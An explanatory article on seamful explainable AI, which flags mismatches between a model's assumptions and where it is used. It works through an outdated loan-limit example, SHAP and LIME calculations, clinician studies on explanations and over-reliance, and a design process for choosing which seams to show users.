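# Seamful explainable AI: showing users where a model's assumptions do not fit its place of use

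## What is a seam in an AI system?

Seamful explainable AI, or Seamful XAI, is a proposal from human-computer interaction research that designers should tell users where an AI system's assumptions do not fit the place in which they use it. Its proponents call such a misfit a seam. *Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) sets out the idea and a design process, and reports a study in which 43 people tried the process. The paper introduces the idea with a story about a loan.

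Ahmed, one of a bank's best customers, applies for a loan. Nadia, a senior loan officer, runs his application through the bank's decision-support software, which rejects him. The software also lists the features of the application that drove the result, and nothing in the list looks wrong to her. But the software was last updated in 2020, when an applicant could have at most three active loans. A regulatory change in 2021 raised the limit to five. Ahmed has four, so the software rejects him under a limit that no longer applies. If Nadia had known this, she could have asked for manual underwriting, in which a person assesses the risk of the loan.

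Ehsan and colleagues wrote this story with six loan officers who had worked with automated lending support, over nine conversations, rather than taking it from a bank's records. The officers described real mismatches between the design of lending software and its use, supplied realistic examples of the feature lists their own systems display, and judged whether the researchers' example seams were useful. The story is therefore decent evidence that people in lending find such a failure believable, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens. A senior officer might also notice the error. If the list gave four active loans as the main reason, an officer who knew the new limit could work out the mistake herself. She would miss it only if she had not heard of the new rule or had no reason to suspect that the software predates it. The second is easy to believe, since a list of features carries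 no date.

Ehsan and colleagues define seams as "mismatches and cracks" between what the makers of an AI system assumed while building it and what the system meets in its deployment context, which means the population, data, equipment, rules and work practices around the system in use. A breakdown is the failure that brings a seam to light. Ahmed's wrong rejection is a breakdown, and the outdated limit is the seam behind it. That seam opened on the day the regulation changed, but it leads to a wrong decision only when someone with four or five loans applies. An applicant with two loans is within both the old and new limits, and one with six is over both.

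An ordinary error need not involve a seam. If a system is right nine times in ten both in its makers' tests and at the bank, it makes mistakes as often as its makers expected. In practice, people also use the word more broadly. A data scientist in the study gave as an example of a seam that the system "can overly focus on one parameter such as credit score", which sounds like a fault in the model wherever anyone uses it.

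Seamless design hides a system's workings and limits so that people can use it without thinking about them. One informant had heard a vice-president of a financial technology company pitch a product this way, with the words "One click, that's it. Plug and play!" Seamful design chooses which seams to reveal and which to hide, so that users can act on them. A screen that listed every known limitation would not be seamful design, because it would not make that choice.

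Updating the limit is plainly the better remedy for this seam, but Nadia can't update the software, and she has a customer in front of her today. A product manager in the study argued that someone who learns that the model misses a regulatory change still can't fix the model, but now understands the failure and knows where to start investigating. The case for showing seams is strongest while users wait for a fix, and for mismatches that nobody can fix.

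### Where the idea comes from

The word "seam" came to AI from ubiquitous computing, the study of computers in everyday objects and places. Mark Weiser, whose vision shaped that field, held that a good tool is invisible, meaning that its user attends to the task and not to the tool. Companies and research funders turned this into a demand for seamless integration. Chalmers and MacColl recount in *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing* that Weiser disagreed. In talks in 1994 and 1995, he called seamlessness misleading and asked for systems with "beautiful seams". One of his examples was combining a paint program with a text editor. Seamless integration forced people to work in only one of the two or to patch their results together crudely, but he wanted each program to keep its own strengths.

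Chalmers and MacColl, at the University of Glasgow, turned this into a design approach. Their proposals included maps of estimated signal strength, and the map of wireless coverage has since become the standard example of seamful design. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) applies it to home Wi-Fi. A person who knows where the dead zones are can avoid them, while a person without the map may reasonably expect perfect coverage everywhere. The map helps even though it doesn't fix the dead zones, because people can move to where the signal is better.

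The Glasgow researchers describe a game played in the streets of Sheffield in 2001 that gives some evidence that people exploit seams. Three runners with satellite positioning chased online players across a shared map. The positioning was off by 12.4 metres on average and by as much as 106 metres. On the first day the runners struggled to catch many players. By the second they had learned where in the city reception was good, and they waited for players to enter those areas. This was one event with three professional performers, so it proves little about people in general, but it shows how people can exploit a seam. The runners discovered the seam through hours of play with immediate feedback. A loan officer gets no such practice, because a rejection under an expired rule looks the same on the screen as a rejection under a valid one.

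Seamful and seamless design complement each other. In 2019, Inman and Ribes rejected the view that the two are opposed. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) summarises their reason, which is that no system reveals everything, so a designer always decides which boundaries to show and which to hide. In an example from Chalmers and MacColl, a mobile phone shows signal strength as a row of bars but normally hides the moment when the network hands a call from one cell to the next.

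Chalmers and MacColl also cautioned that helping users adapt a system to their own ends may be a bad choice where legal, medical or educational reasons call for consistent interaction. This concern is harder to dismiss for the work of Ehsan and colleagues than it was for a street game, because some of their examples come from lending and medicine.

### Models and explanations

Most of these systems contain a trained model, a program that turns a description of a case, such as an applicant's income, credit score and number of active loans, into an output, such as a probability of repayment. A training procedure, not a programmer, determines how much each item counts. It adjusts numbers inside the program until its outputs come close to the known outcomes of past cases. The model therefore reflects patterns in the records of particular people from particular years. Programmers then add ordinary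 code around the model, such as a rule that declines applications below a threshold probability. An old limit on active loans could be in that code or in the patterns the model learned from past decisions, and it makes no difference to Nadia which.

Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods that help people understand why an AI system produced an output. Ehsan and Riedl treat an explanation as an answer to a why-question. A very common form of answer is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. These numbers usually appear on screen as a short list or a bar chart beside the result. Ahmed's chart might show bars for his credit score and income pointing towards approval, and a longer bar for his four active loans pointing towards rejection.

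*Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) describes the same kind of display in a hospital, where a doctor sees a bar chart of the features that mattered most for one patient's predicted diagnosis. The chart may be correct and still not warn the doctor that the model had limited training data for this patient's sub-group, or that the nurses have noticed relevant symptoms in the visiting family. Ehsan and colleagues distinguish feature-level explanations, which answer "why", from seams, which answer "why not", that is, why the system could not take something into account.

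### Six kinds of seam

Ehsan and colleagues file seams by the stage of a system's life in which they arise, from data collection to maintenance. For judging whether anyone could detect a seam, and what a user could do about it, it is more useful to ask what the mistaken assumption was about. Six kinds cover the ground reasonably well:

- A population seam arises when the people or cases in use differ from those in the training data. The usual example is a system whose training data come from North America and whose users work in South Asia.
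- A measurement or data-entry seam arises when an input does not mean what the builders took it to mean. A loan officer in the study pointed out that reports from several credit bureaus may conflict, and that the conflict affects the system's decision.
- Some seams concern information that the model never receives. Ehsan and Riedl describe a salesman whose software recommends a price from sales quotas, costs and the prices other clients pay. The client walks out, perhaps because of a shared history that the recommendation did not honour.
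- A prediction-target seam arises when the model predicts something other than what its users care about. Suppose a bank wants to know who will repay, but trains its model on which applications its officers approved in the past. The model then predicts approval, old prejudices included.
- Rules and policy give rise to seams like the one in the loan story.
- A workflow seam concerns what people do with the output. The study's lending scenario includes a junior officer, Marco. A builder who assumed that every officer would check a recommendation against long experience assumed something that Marco does not have.

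The types of seam overlap. For example, an XAI researcher in the study named annotator bias, where the people who labelled the training cases judged them unfairly. This can count as a measurement seam, because the labels are bad measurements, or as a prediction-target seam, because the model learns to predict the annotators' judgments instead of the truth.

A single failure can also involve more than one kind of seam. Two industry researchers in the study discussed software for planning radiotherapy. Its training data came from North America, which creates a population seam when the software is used in South Asia. But one of the researchers added that South Asian clinics normally give higher doses per session because machines and electricity fail. Even a patient who closely resembled the North American ones might therefore need a different plan. Telling a doctor only that "the training data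 are from North America" would leave out the difference in dosing, which is the more useful information.

### What "distribution shift" covers

Machine-learning researchers have a more precise vocabulary for part of this territory. Write X for the inputs of a case and Y for the correct output. P(X) then stands for the mix of inputs, or how common each sort of case is. P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X, stands for the relation between inputs and correct outputs: among cases with the same inputs, how often is each output the right one? Together they fix the whole statistical picture, since

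P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X).

A distribution shift is any difference in distribution between the training data and the cases met in use. In a covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. In a concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the correct output for the same input changes. Both can happen together.

A covariate shift can lower a model's overall accuracy even when the model and the groups it serves stay the same. In an invented example, a lender's model is right for 95% of salaried applicants and 70% of self-employed ones. In the lender's test cases, 80% of applicants are salaried, so overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. The lender then opens a branch in a town where only 40% of applicants are salaried, and accuracy there is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%. The error rate doubles because a larger share of applicants are self-employed, and the model was already less accurate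 for them.

Ahmed's case is a concept shift. For an applicant who has four active loans and is otherwise sound, the probability that approval is the correct decision is 0 under the 2020 limit and close to 1 from 2021. The mix of applicants may not have changed, and training on more data from before the change would only reinforce the model's error. The radiotherapy example is also a concept shift, but across places rather than over time, since the correct plan for the same patient differs from one clinic to another.

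Population seams are typically covariate shifts, and a change of rules typically produces a concept shift. Measurement seams can be both at once. If staff at one branch enter monthly income where the training data used annual income, the recorded incomes are a twelfth of what they should be, which changes P(X). A recorded income of 4,000 also belongs to a much richer person than it did in training, which changes P(Y|X).

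The two terms largely fail to describe the remaining kinds of seam, because both compare training with use after someone has already decided what X and Y are. The history between the salesman and his client was missing from X during training and still is, so the model cannot account for it even if nothing shifts. If the missing circumstance suddenly becomes common, as budget cuts did in the pandemic, P(Y|X) will change, but that change will not reveal what was missing. A model that learned to predict past approvals may go on predicting them very well, even though approval was the wrong Y in training and still is in use. Workflow seams arise after the model has produced its output. Nadia and Marco could receive identical recommendations on identical applicants, and one of them could still make worse decisions for the bank. Even a thorough comparison of old data with new would not reveal the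 problem in any of these cases.

A distribution shift is not a seam if the builders expected a different population and prepared the system for it, because there is then no mismatch between their assumptions and the place of use.

### How the idea reached AI

For years, researchers mostly applied seamful design to devices. Hengesbach (2022) lists wearable computing, navigation and games among the areas they explored. Eslami and Karahalios (2019), in *Embracing Seamfulness and Uncertainty in Designing around Hidden Algorithms*, applied it to the algorithms that shape people's lives online. They wanted seams in the interface to prompt users to engage with an algorithm and gain some understanding of it, even if that understanding was uncertain.

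The call for seamful explanations in XAI came in 2021, in Ehsan and Riedl's *Explainability Pitfalls*. The paper discusses a study in which people with and without a background in AI watched three robots that behaved identically but explained themselves differently. One robot displayed only unlabelled numbers. Both groups trusted the numbers more than was warranted, and the participants with an AI background rated this robot as more intelligent even though they understood it least. Ehsan and Riedl suggested seamful design as one remedy. At this stage, "seamful" roughly described an explanation with some friction in it, which might make people stop and think before accepting it. Their example was an interactive "what if" prompt, which helps a user see how the output varies with the inputs but need not involve any mismatch with the place of use.

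The narrower meaning dates from the November 2022 preprint by Ehsan and colleagues, which was formally published in 2024. They acknowledge earlier calls for seamful design in AI, including one by Kaur and colleagues from the same year as the preprint, and claim to be the first to define seams explicitly for AI systems. Research in ubiquitous computing had dealt with seams after they appeared in use, and Ehsan and colleagues ask designers to anticipate them before release as well.

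The definition has still not completely settled since then. Lincroft and colleagues observe that work on AI has so far looked for seams at the scale of deployment, between a model and its context. They apply the word to a gap inside the product, between a chat window that presents one finished reply and a model that computes it token by token (a token is a word or part of one). They regard this as the same kind of mismatch in a different place. This use is looser than the one in the loan story, because the gap exists even if every rule, population and workflow matches what the builders expected.

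## What does a feature-attribution explanation leave out?

How software calculates a feature attribution determines whether the one on Nadia's screen could have warned her about the outdated limit. Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, count SHAP among the most widely adopted methods in healthcare. SHAP's arithmetic is simple enough to follow in a loan example.

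### How SHAP divides up a score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. Imagine the group assembling one member at a time, and note how much the proceeds change when a particular person joins. That change may depend on who is already there, so the formula averages it over every possible order of joining. SHAP treats the input features as the members and the model's output as the proceeds. The attribution of feature i is

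φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i.

- F is the set of all features, and |F| and |S| are the numbers of features in F and in S.
- v(S) is the output to expect from the model if one knows only the features in S. SHAP holds those features at their values in the case at hand and averages the model's output over background data, usually a sample of past cases, for the rest.
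- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in that expected output on also learning feature i.
- The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. (The sign ! stands for a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! = 1.)

In an invented version of the bank's software, every applicant starts with 40 points and gets 4 more for each step of repayment grade and 3 more for each income band. The software takes off 20 points if active loans exceed three, and approval needs 60. Ahmed has grade 5, income band 4 and four loans, so he scores 40 + 20 + 12 − 20 = 52 and the software rejects him. In the background data, also invented, the average grade is 3, the average band is 3, and 10% of applicants are over the limit. The average score is therefore 40 + 12 + 9 − 2 = 59. If the features are independent of each other, the formula gives this for Ahmed's active loans:

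| Features already known (S) | Share of orders | Expected score without his loans | Expected score with his loans | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 59 | 41 | −18 |
| Repayment grade | 1/6 | 67 | 49 | −18 |
| Income band | 1/6 | 62 | 44 | −18 |
| Both | 1/3 | 70 | 52 | −18 |

The attribution for Ahmed's loans is −18. Every row gives the same change because this score adds up separate terms. In a model whose features interact, the rows would differ. For an additive score, each feature's attribution is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average. Ahmed's grade gets 4 × (5 − 3) = +8, his income 3 × (4 − 3) = +3, and his loans −20 × (1 − 0.1) = −18. Adding these to the average score of 59 gives his score of 52.

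The software applies a 20-point penalty, but the bar on the chart shows 18 because SHAP compares Ahmed with an average applicant, whose score already includes a tenth of the penalty.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties. The numbers must add up to the model's output for the case. A feature that is absent from the case must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same, whatever the other features are, that feature's attribution must not fall. These properties are sensible, but they all concern the fit between the explanation and the model, so a model could be wrong about every applicant and its SHAP values could still satisfy all three.

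### LIME and saliency maps

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of one case, for example by deleting words from a document, and runs each copy through the model. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, using only a few features and giving more weight to copies that resemble the original case. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. They describe how the original model behaves near this one case, and may misdescribe it elsewhere. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual settings do not reproduce Shapley values, so SHAP and LIME can give the same feature different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting the linear model introduces its own uncertainty, which a bar chart normally doesn't show.

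For images, explanations usually take the form of a saliency map, which colours the picture by importance, because a list of pixels would be useless to a radiologist. Many of these maps rely on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as some value inside the model changes. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The most common method was Grad-CAM, which computes a heatmap from gradients at a late layer of the network. A heatmap shows where the influential parts of an image are, but the viewer has to work out what about them mattered.

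### The rule changes and the explanation does not

A SHAP value depends on the model, the case and the background data. Its formula has no term for the correct decision. In the notation for distribution shift, SHAP uses the model and P(X), the mix of inputs, but not P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and correct outputs. An earlier P(Y|X) shaped the model's weights, or an earlier regulation set its limit. But once the bank has installed the model, changes in the outside world don't alter its weights, and therefore don't alter the attributions.

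Ahmed's chart would have shown +8, +3 and −18 in 2020, when rejecting him was correct, and it shows the same numbers after the regulation changed, when he should score 72. An officer who decided from the chart alone would have to treat him the same way both times, and would be wrong once. More skill in reading charts wouldn't help her, since the two charts are identical, so she needs to learn about the new rule from another source.

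LIME and saliency maps have the same limitation. LIME only runs altered copies of a case through the model, and a saliency map is computed from the model and the image. The same is true of any explanation method that takes no information about recent correct outcomes. Applying the Shapley formula to the model's error instead of its score would give a result that responds to a new rule, but this requires recent cases with known correct answers. Software that detects shift starts from such cases, but Nadia does not have them.

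Attributions change when the model changes. If a programmer raised the limit to five, and nobody in the background data had more than five loans, the average score would be 61 and Ahmed's chart would read +8, +3 and 0. Attributions also change when somebody refreshes the background data, and this can make the problem harder to spot. Suppose that after the new regulation more customers take out a fourth loan, so that 30% of applicants exceed the old limit instead of 10%. The average score falls to 55, and the bar for Ahmed's loans shrinks from −18 to −14, even though the software now wrongly rejects more people.

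### Would Nadia notice anything wrong?

In the invented example, Ehsan and colleagues are only partly convincing when they claim that nothing in the list seems off to Nadia. Active loans have by far the longest bar, and without it Ahmed would have had 70 points, enough for approval. That is a strong hint that something is wrong for an officer who knows the new limit, but anyone else would find the bar plausible, since many lenders would see a fourth loan as a sign of risk.

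The chart also does not show how the score changes with the number of loans. It gives a number only for Ahmed's four loans. With three, the bar would be +2, and with five it would still be −18, so a person who compared the charts of several applicants could work out that the software has a sharp cut-off between three and four. A single chart is equally compatible with a model that deducts a few points for every additional loan. Nadia would have more reason to be suspicious if she knew that the software was applying a fixed limit, because regulators change fixed limits.

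Real applications contain more items than this one, and several tend to go together. Suppose the form also records whether an applicant's total debt is high, that this is true of exactly the applicants with more than three loans, and that the model ignores it. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected score given the known features, so learning that debt is high lowers it just as much as learning about the loans. Whichever of the two comes first in an order gets the whole −18 and the other gets nothing, so on average each gets −9. The chart now shows +8, +3, −9 and −9, and its most natural reading is that Ahmed has borrowed too much. If the software instead treats features as independent, which Lundberg and Lee offer as a simplification, debt gets zero and loans get −18 again. The founding paper's claim is therefore more believable for some versions of SHAP than for others, and a loan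 officer can't be expected to know which version her bank bought.

Other kinds of seam leave even less of a trace. In the example of the salesman and his client, their shared history has no bar because it is not an input to the pricing software. When a system is used on a population poorly represented in its training data, the chart still shows bars of ordinary length. Measurement seams may be easier to catch. If a clerk enters monthly income where the model requires annual income, the chart will show a large penalty for income, which an officer who knows that the applicant is well paid can question.

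### "Why" and "why not"

Ehsan and colleagues intend seams, which answer "why not", to complement feature lists, which answer "why". But people also use "why not" to ask about the model, as Ahmed might when he asks why the software did not approve him. A counterfactual explanation answers this by finding the smallest change to the inputs that would flip the output. Here, that change is closing one loan, since Ahmed scores 72 with three loans. This accurately describes the software but is bad advice for Ahmed, who is already entitled to approval and might pay off a loan early for nothing. Like an attribution, a counterfactual depends only on the model and its inputs, so it does not reflect the change in the regulation either. One can also phrase the question about the seam as a "why", as in "why is the limit still three?"

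Attributions and counterfactuals describe the model, while a seam is a mismatch between the model's assumptions and the place where people use it. Even an attribution method that described the model perfectly would therefore not help Nadia find the seam.

### What attributions can still reveal

Attributions can still help find mismatches. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Such headers would be absent or meaningless elsewhere, and the program was right on only 57.3% of a new collection of web pages about the two subjects. A second version, trained after people had removed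 many such words, scored 88.6% on the original test and 69.0% on the web pages. After seeing explanations from both versions, people recruited online with no expertise in machine learning could usually pick the one that would do better in the real world.

The program had a seam because its makers assumed, when they tested it, that future documents would look like newsgroup posts. An attribution revealed the seam before anyone used the program.

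Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a deliberately bad image classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies. Every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to call an animal a wolf if the background was snowy. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with the influential parts of each image highlighted. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The students had all taken a graduate course in machine learning, and answering the same questions twice about the same pictures may have prompted some to look harder the second time, but the rise from 12 to 25 is still large.

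In these cases the mistake was visible in the features. Anyone can see that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf, so the reader's general knowledge supplied what the attribution lacked. Ribeiro and colleagues openly rely on this, arguing that people usually have prior knowledge of the subject and can use it to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasons for it. The outdated limit is a much harder case because the number of active loans is a relevant feature. Nadia needs to know a recent fact about regulation to object, not just have a general knowledge of lending.

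### Clinicians and biased models

The students in the snow experiment knew how image classifiers go wrong, but most users don't. In a randomised study published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians recognise when a model is biased. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each saw nine short descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

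Clinicians diagnosed two of the cases without AI, as a baseline, and six with a model's predictions. The model was reasonably accurate in three of those six, and the researchers had deliberately biased it in the other three. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions alone (231 people) or with heatmaps of the X-ray (226 people). Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much each condition changed their accuracy from that baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

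| | Predictions alone | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Biased models clearly did a lot of harm, but it is much less certain that the heatmaps reduced it. The estimated reduction was 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the data are compatible with both a slight increase in harm and a recovery of more than half the loss. The researchers' conclusion that explanations "did not mitigate" the damage is therefore somewhat too firm. Some later writers have gone further. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall with explanations while arguing that transparency can be counterproductive, but omits the larger fall without them.

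This result is a more serious problem for defenders of attributions than the loan story, because the explanation did contain evidence of the fault. For patients over 80, the heatmaps highlighted areas of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. To use that evidence, a clinician had to notice that the heatmap highlighted bone, realise that low bone density is a sign of age, and conclude that the model was diagnosing by age. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reported that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that models could be systematically biased. People who don't know about this kind of fault are unlikely to deduce it from a heatmap. The researchers suggested that text might work better than images.

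### Text explanations and over-reliance

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested written explanations as well as saliency maps with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 images, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's suggestion alone, with a saliency map, with a written explanation, or with both. The researchers arranged for the suggestion to be right 70% of the time. Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, regardless of whether the suggestion was right.

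Averaged over all images, the four conditions did not differ significantly. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text and map together, and 6.2 points less accurate than with the map alone. Text led to over-reliance, meaning that participants accepted wrong AI outputs. They still liked text best. They also judged the model with saliency maps to be 17% less accurate than the model with text, although both were equally accurate by design.

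In Kayser and colleagues' study of chest X-rays, explanations full of errors helped people notice that a suggestion was wrong. But when a wrong suggestion came with a written explanation rated largely correct, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with it than when it came with no explanation. Ahmed's chart is also an accurate explanation of a wrong decision. He does have four active loans, his grade and income are as stated, and the numbers add up to the score, so a reader who checks every item will find nothing to correct. Lending differs greatly from reading chest X-rays, and the study did not test feature lists, but its finding suggests that an accurate account of the inputs could make a wrong decision under an expired rule more persuasive.

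### Newer studies

In some later studies, explanations raised clinicians' average accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the mean of their success rates on diseased and healthy cases) of 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. With explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a radiography study by Prinster and colleagues in which explanations that pointed to features of the individual image improved accuracy more than explanations that compared it with typical examples. The gain from explanations was small in a study of 35 neurosurgeons, which Ud Din and colleagues rate among the most reliable studies. AI predictions raised accuracy from 82.5%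 to 87.7%, and adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that was not statistically significant. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* found that clinicians considered such support useful but that it had limited impact on their diagnoses.

An average gain in how well people use AI advice doesn't show that they have become better at catching its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the share of cases in which participants accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice, by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance, so the improvement must have come from cases where the advice was right. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports a similar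 pattern in clinical research, where almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell right from wrong. It also cites dermatology experiments in which explanations made lay people more inclined to follow the AI, while experienced physicians were more resistant to its errors.

An explanation could raise average accuracy and still do harm where there is a seam. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it makes people 3 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, good or bad. If the advice is right nine times in ten, accuracy rises by 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4 points, and the explanation would look successful in a trial. But among sound applicants with four or five active loans, where the outdated software is always wrong, accuracy falls by 3 points. Researchers would miss this unless they deliberately included such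 cases in the trial and counted them separately.

Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 33 explicitly measured trust, and 24 of these found that explanations increased it. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations reduce the uncritical acceptance of wrong predictions. Two found that they did, and both used explanations designed for that purpose. One added friction and the other presented opposing arguments. Two other studies found harm. In one, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases that the researchers had chosen because it was wrong. Of the last two, one found no effect and the other had mixed results. Six studies are too few to settle the question, and the median study in the review had ten clinicians.

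Under-reliance is also a danger. According to *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), controlled studies of systems that offer a second opinion have found that clinicians more often go wrong by ignoring good advice. Where that is the main problem, an explanation that makes people more accepting is an improvement. According to the same paper, which draws on 2023 work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an output less effort than accepting it blindly. Ahmed's chart makes it easy to check that he has four active loans. Looking up the current limit would also be easy, but the chart gives Nadia no reason to do it.

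## How are seams found and chosen for display?

Someone has to notice the outdated limit before anyone can warn Nadia about it. Ehsan and colleagues propose a process in which a team imagines how an AI system could fail in use, works back from each failure to the mistaken assumptions that could cause it, and decides which of those assumptions users should know about. The team would usually be the people who build the system, but loan officers and other users can take part.

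Ehsan and colleagues refined the process through 17 discussions among themselves, four focus groups with 11 practitioners and researchers from companies and universities, and four pilot studies. They offer it as a starting point rather than a prescription.

### Step 1: imagining breakdowns

The team first lists several breakdowns, or ways things could go wrong once people use the system. Ehsan and Riedl's examples are technical failures, unfair treatment of particular groups, over-reliance, and deskilling (users losing the ability to do the job themselves). The team should picture a range of users and conditions, not just an ideal user who does everything as planned.

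Starting from breakdowns keeps the search for seams manageable. Every system rests on a huge number of assumptions, most of which never cause trouble, so a team that started by listing assumptions instead would have no obvious place to stop.

Over-reliance can illustrate the whole process. In an invented session, the team behind the bank's software writes, "Marco, a junior loan officer, accepts wrong rejections without checking them."

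### Step 2: tracing and writing the seams

The team then asks what it could do to make the breakdown happen. This question comes from Anticipatory Failure Determination, a technique that engineers use in high-stakes fields such as nuclear power. The technique is part of TRIZ, the Theory of Inventive Problem Solving. Engineers list the ways they could cause a failure, then look for ways to prevent each one.

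"How could we get Marco to accept wrong rejections?" is a more definite task than "what might be wrong with our software?", and it may also overcome some people's reluctance to criticise their own work. One participant in the study said people's first impulse when they think of a breakdown is to prevent it. Others said they tend to jump to solutions before they understand the problem. An industry researcher particularly enjoyed the "super villain thinking". However, the technique doesn't show how likely each cause is, and a team playing the villain can think of a far-fetched cause as easily as a common one.

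The team searches systematically by going through six stages of the system's life: data collection, model training, model testing, data input, use of outputs, and updates and maintenance. Ehsan and colleagues included the last three, which take place after release, because the usual list of stages ends with testing and leaves out how people work with the system.

The team writes each seam as the difference between an expectation and a reality. It asks what the builders expected during design, and then what could happen in actual use. Continuing the invented session, the whiteboard for over-reliance might look like this:

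| Stage | How the builders could cause over-reliance | Expectation | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Use past decisions without checking which ones the bank later reversed | Past decisions were right | The bank reversed some of them on appeal |
| Model training | Train the model to give a plain yes or no, however close the case | Most cases are clear | Many applicants are close to the threshold |
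| Model testing | Test the software on its own, without officers | Officers will catch its mistakes | Nobody has measured how many they catch |
| Data input | Replace a missing credit report with average values and don't mark them | Every applicant has a credit report | Some recent immigrants have none |
| Use of outputs | Ask officers for a written reason only when they disagree with the software | Officers compare each result with their own experience | Junior officers have little experience, and agreeing is quicker |
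| Updates and maintenance | Keep the 2020 limit on active loans and show no date | The limit stays at three | It rose to five in 2021 |

The builders can fill in the "expectation" column from memory, but they may not know enough to fill in much of the "reality" column. For example, a programmer at a software company may not know how junior staff treat a recommendation, which loan officers do know.

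In 2020, the team could not have entered the new limit of five. It could at most have written that the limit might change, which would have given Nadia a reason to check the date but not the new rule. Ehsan and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the process after release, for example every quarter. Even with quarterly reviews, the bank could wrongly reject applicants for up to three months.

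### Step 3: choosing seams for the card

By this point the team may have more seams than any user would want to read. Ehsan and colleagues suggest keeping a seam only if it serves at least one of three user goals:

- Actionability: the information helps the user take informed action on the AI's recommendation. Participants in the study suggested asking a colleague to double-check a case, or advising a customer to correct a credit report.
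- Contestability: the information gives the user what they need to justify saying no to the AI. A user who knows about a fault can point to it when the organisation presses staff to follow the software.
- Appropriation: the information helps the user adapt the output and use it in a way that its designers did not plan.

The team puts the chosen seams on a Reflection Card, a panel that can appear in the system's interface, and marks each one with stickers for the goals it serves. The team can hide the other seams. If too many remain, it can rank them by their number of stickers or by how well they fit the organisation's aims. Lincroft and colleagues also say that what to reveal in seamful design generally depends on what the user is meant to do with it.

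In the invented session, the seam about active loans serves actionability, because Marco can send an applicant with four or five loans for manual underwriting. It also serves contestability, because the new regulation justifies overruling the software. The seam about missing credit reports serves actionability as well, since he can ask for other proof of past repayments. It serves appropriation because he can treat the result as a judgment on income and debts only, and assess the credit history himself. The team hides the fact that nobody tested the software with officers, because Marco can't do anything about that with an application in front of him. The finished card might read:

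> **Check these before you accept a rejection**
>
> **Active loans.** We expected the limit to stay at three active loans. It has been five since 2021. The software still rejects applicants with four or five. *Stickers: actionability, contestability.*
>
> **Credit reports.** We expected every applicant to have a credit report. If there is none, the software uses average values and does not mark them. *Stickers: actionability, appropriation.*

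The seam about reversed decisions is harder to judge. "Some of the decisions we trained on were wrong" gives Marco grounds for overruling a rejection, so it passes the contestability test. But it gives him the same grounds whether the rejection is right or wrong, so acting on it might replace his over-reliance with under-reliance. The entry on active loans is much more useful because it shows him which rejections to doubt. None of the three goals requires a seam to show which decisions to doubt, and a team would do well to add that condition.

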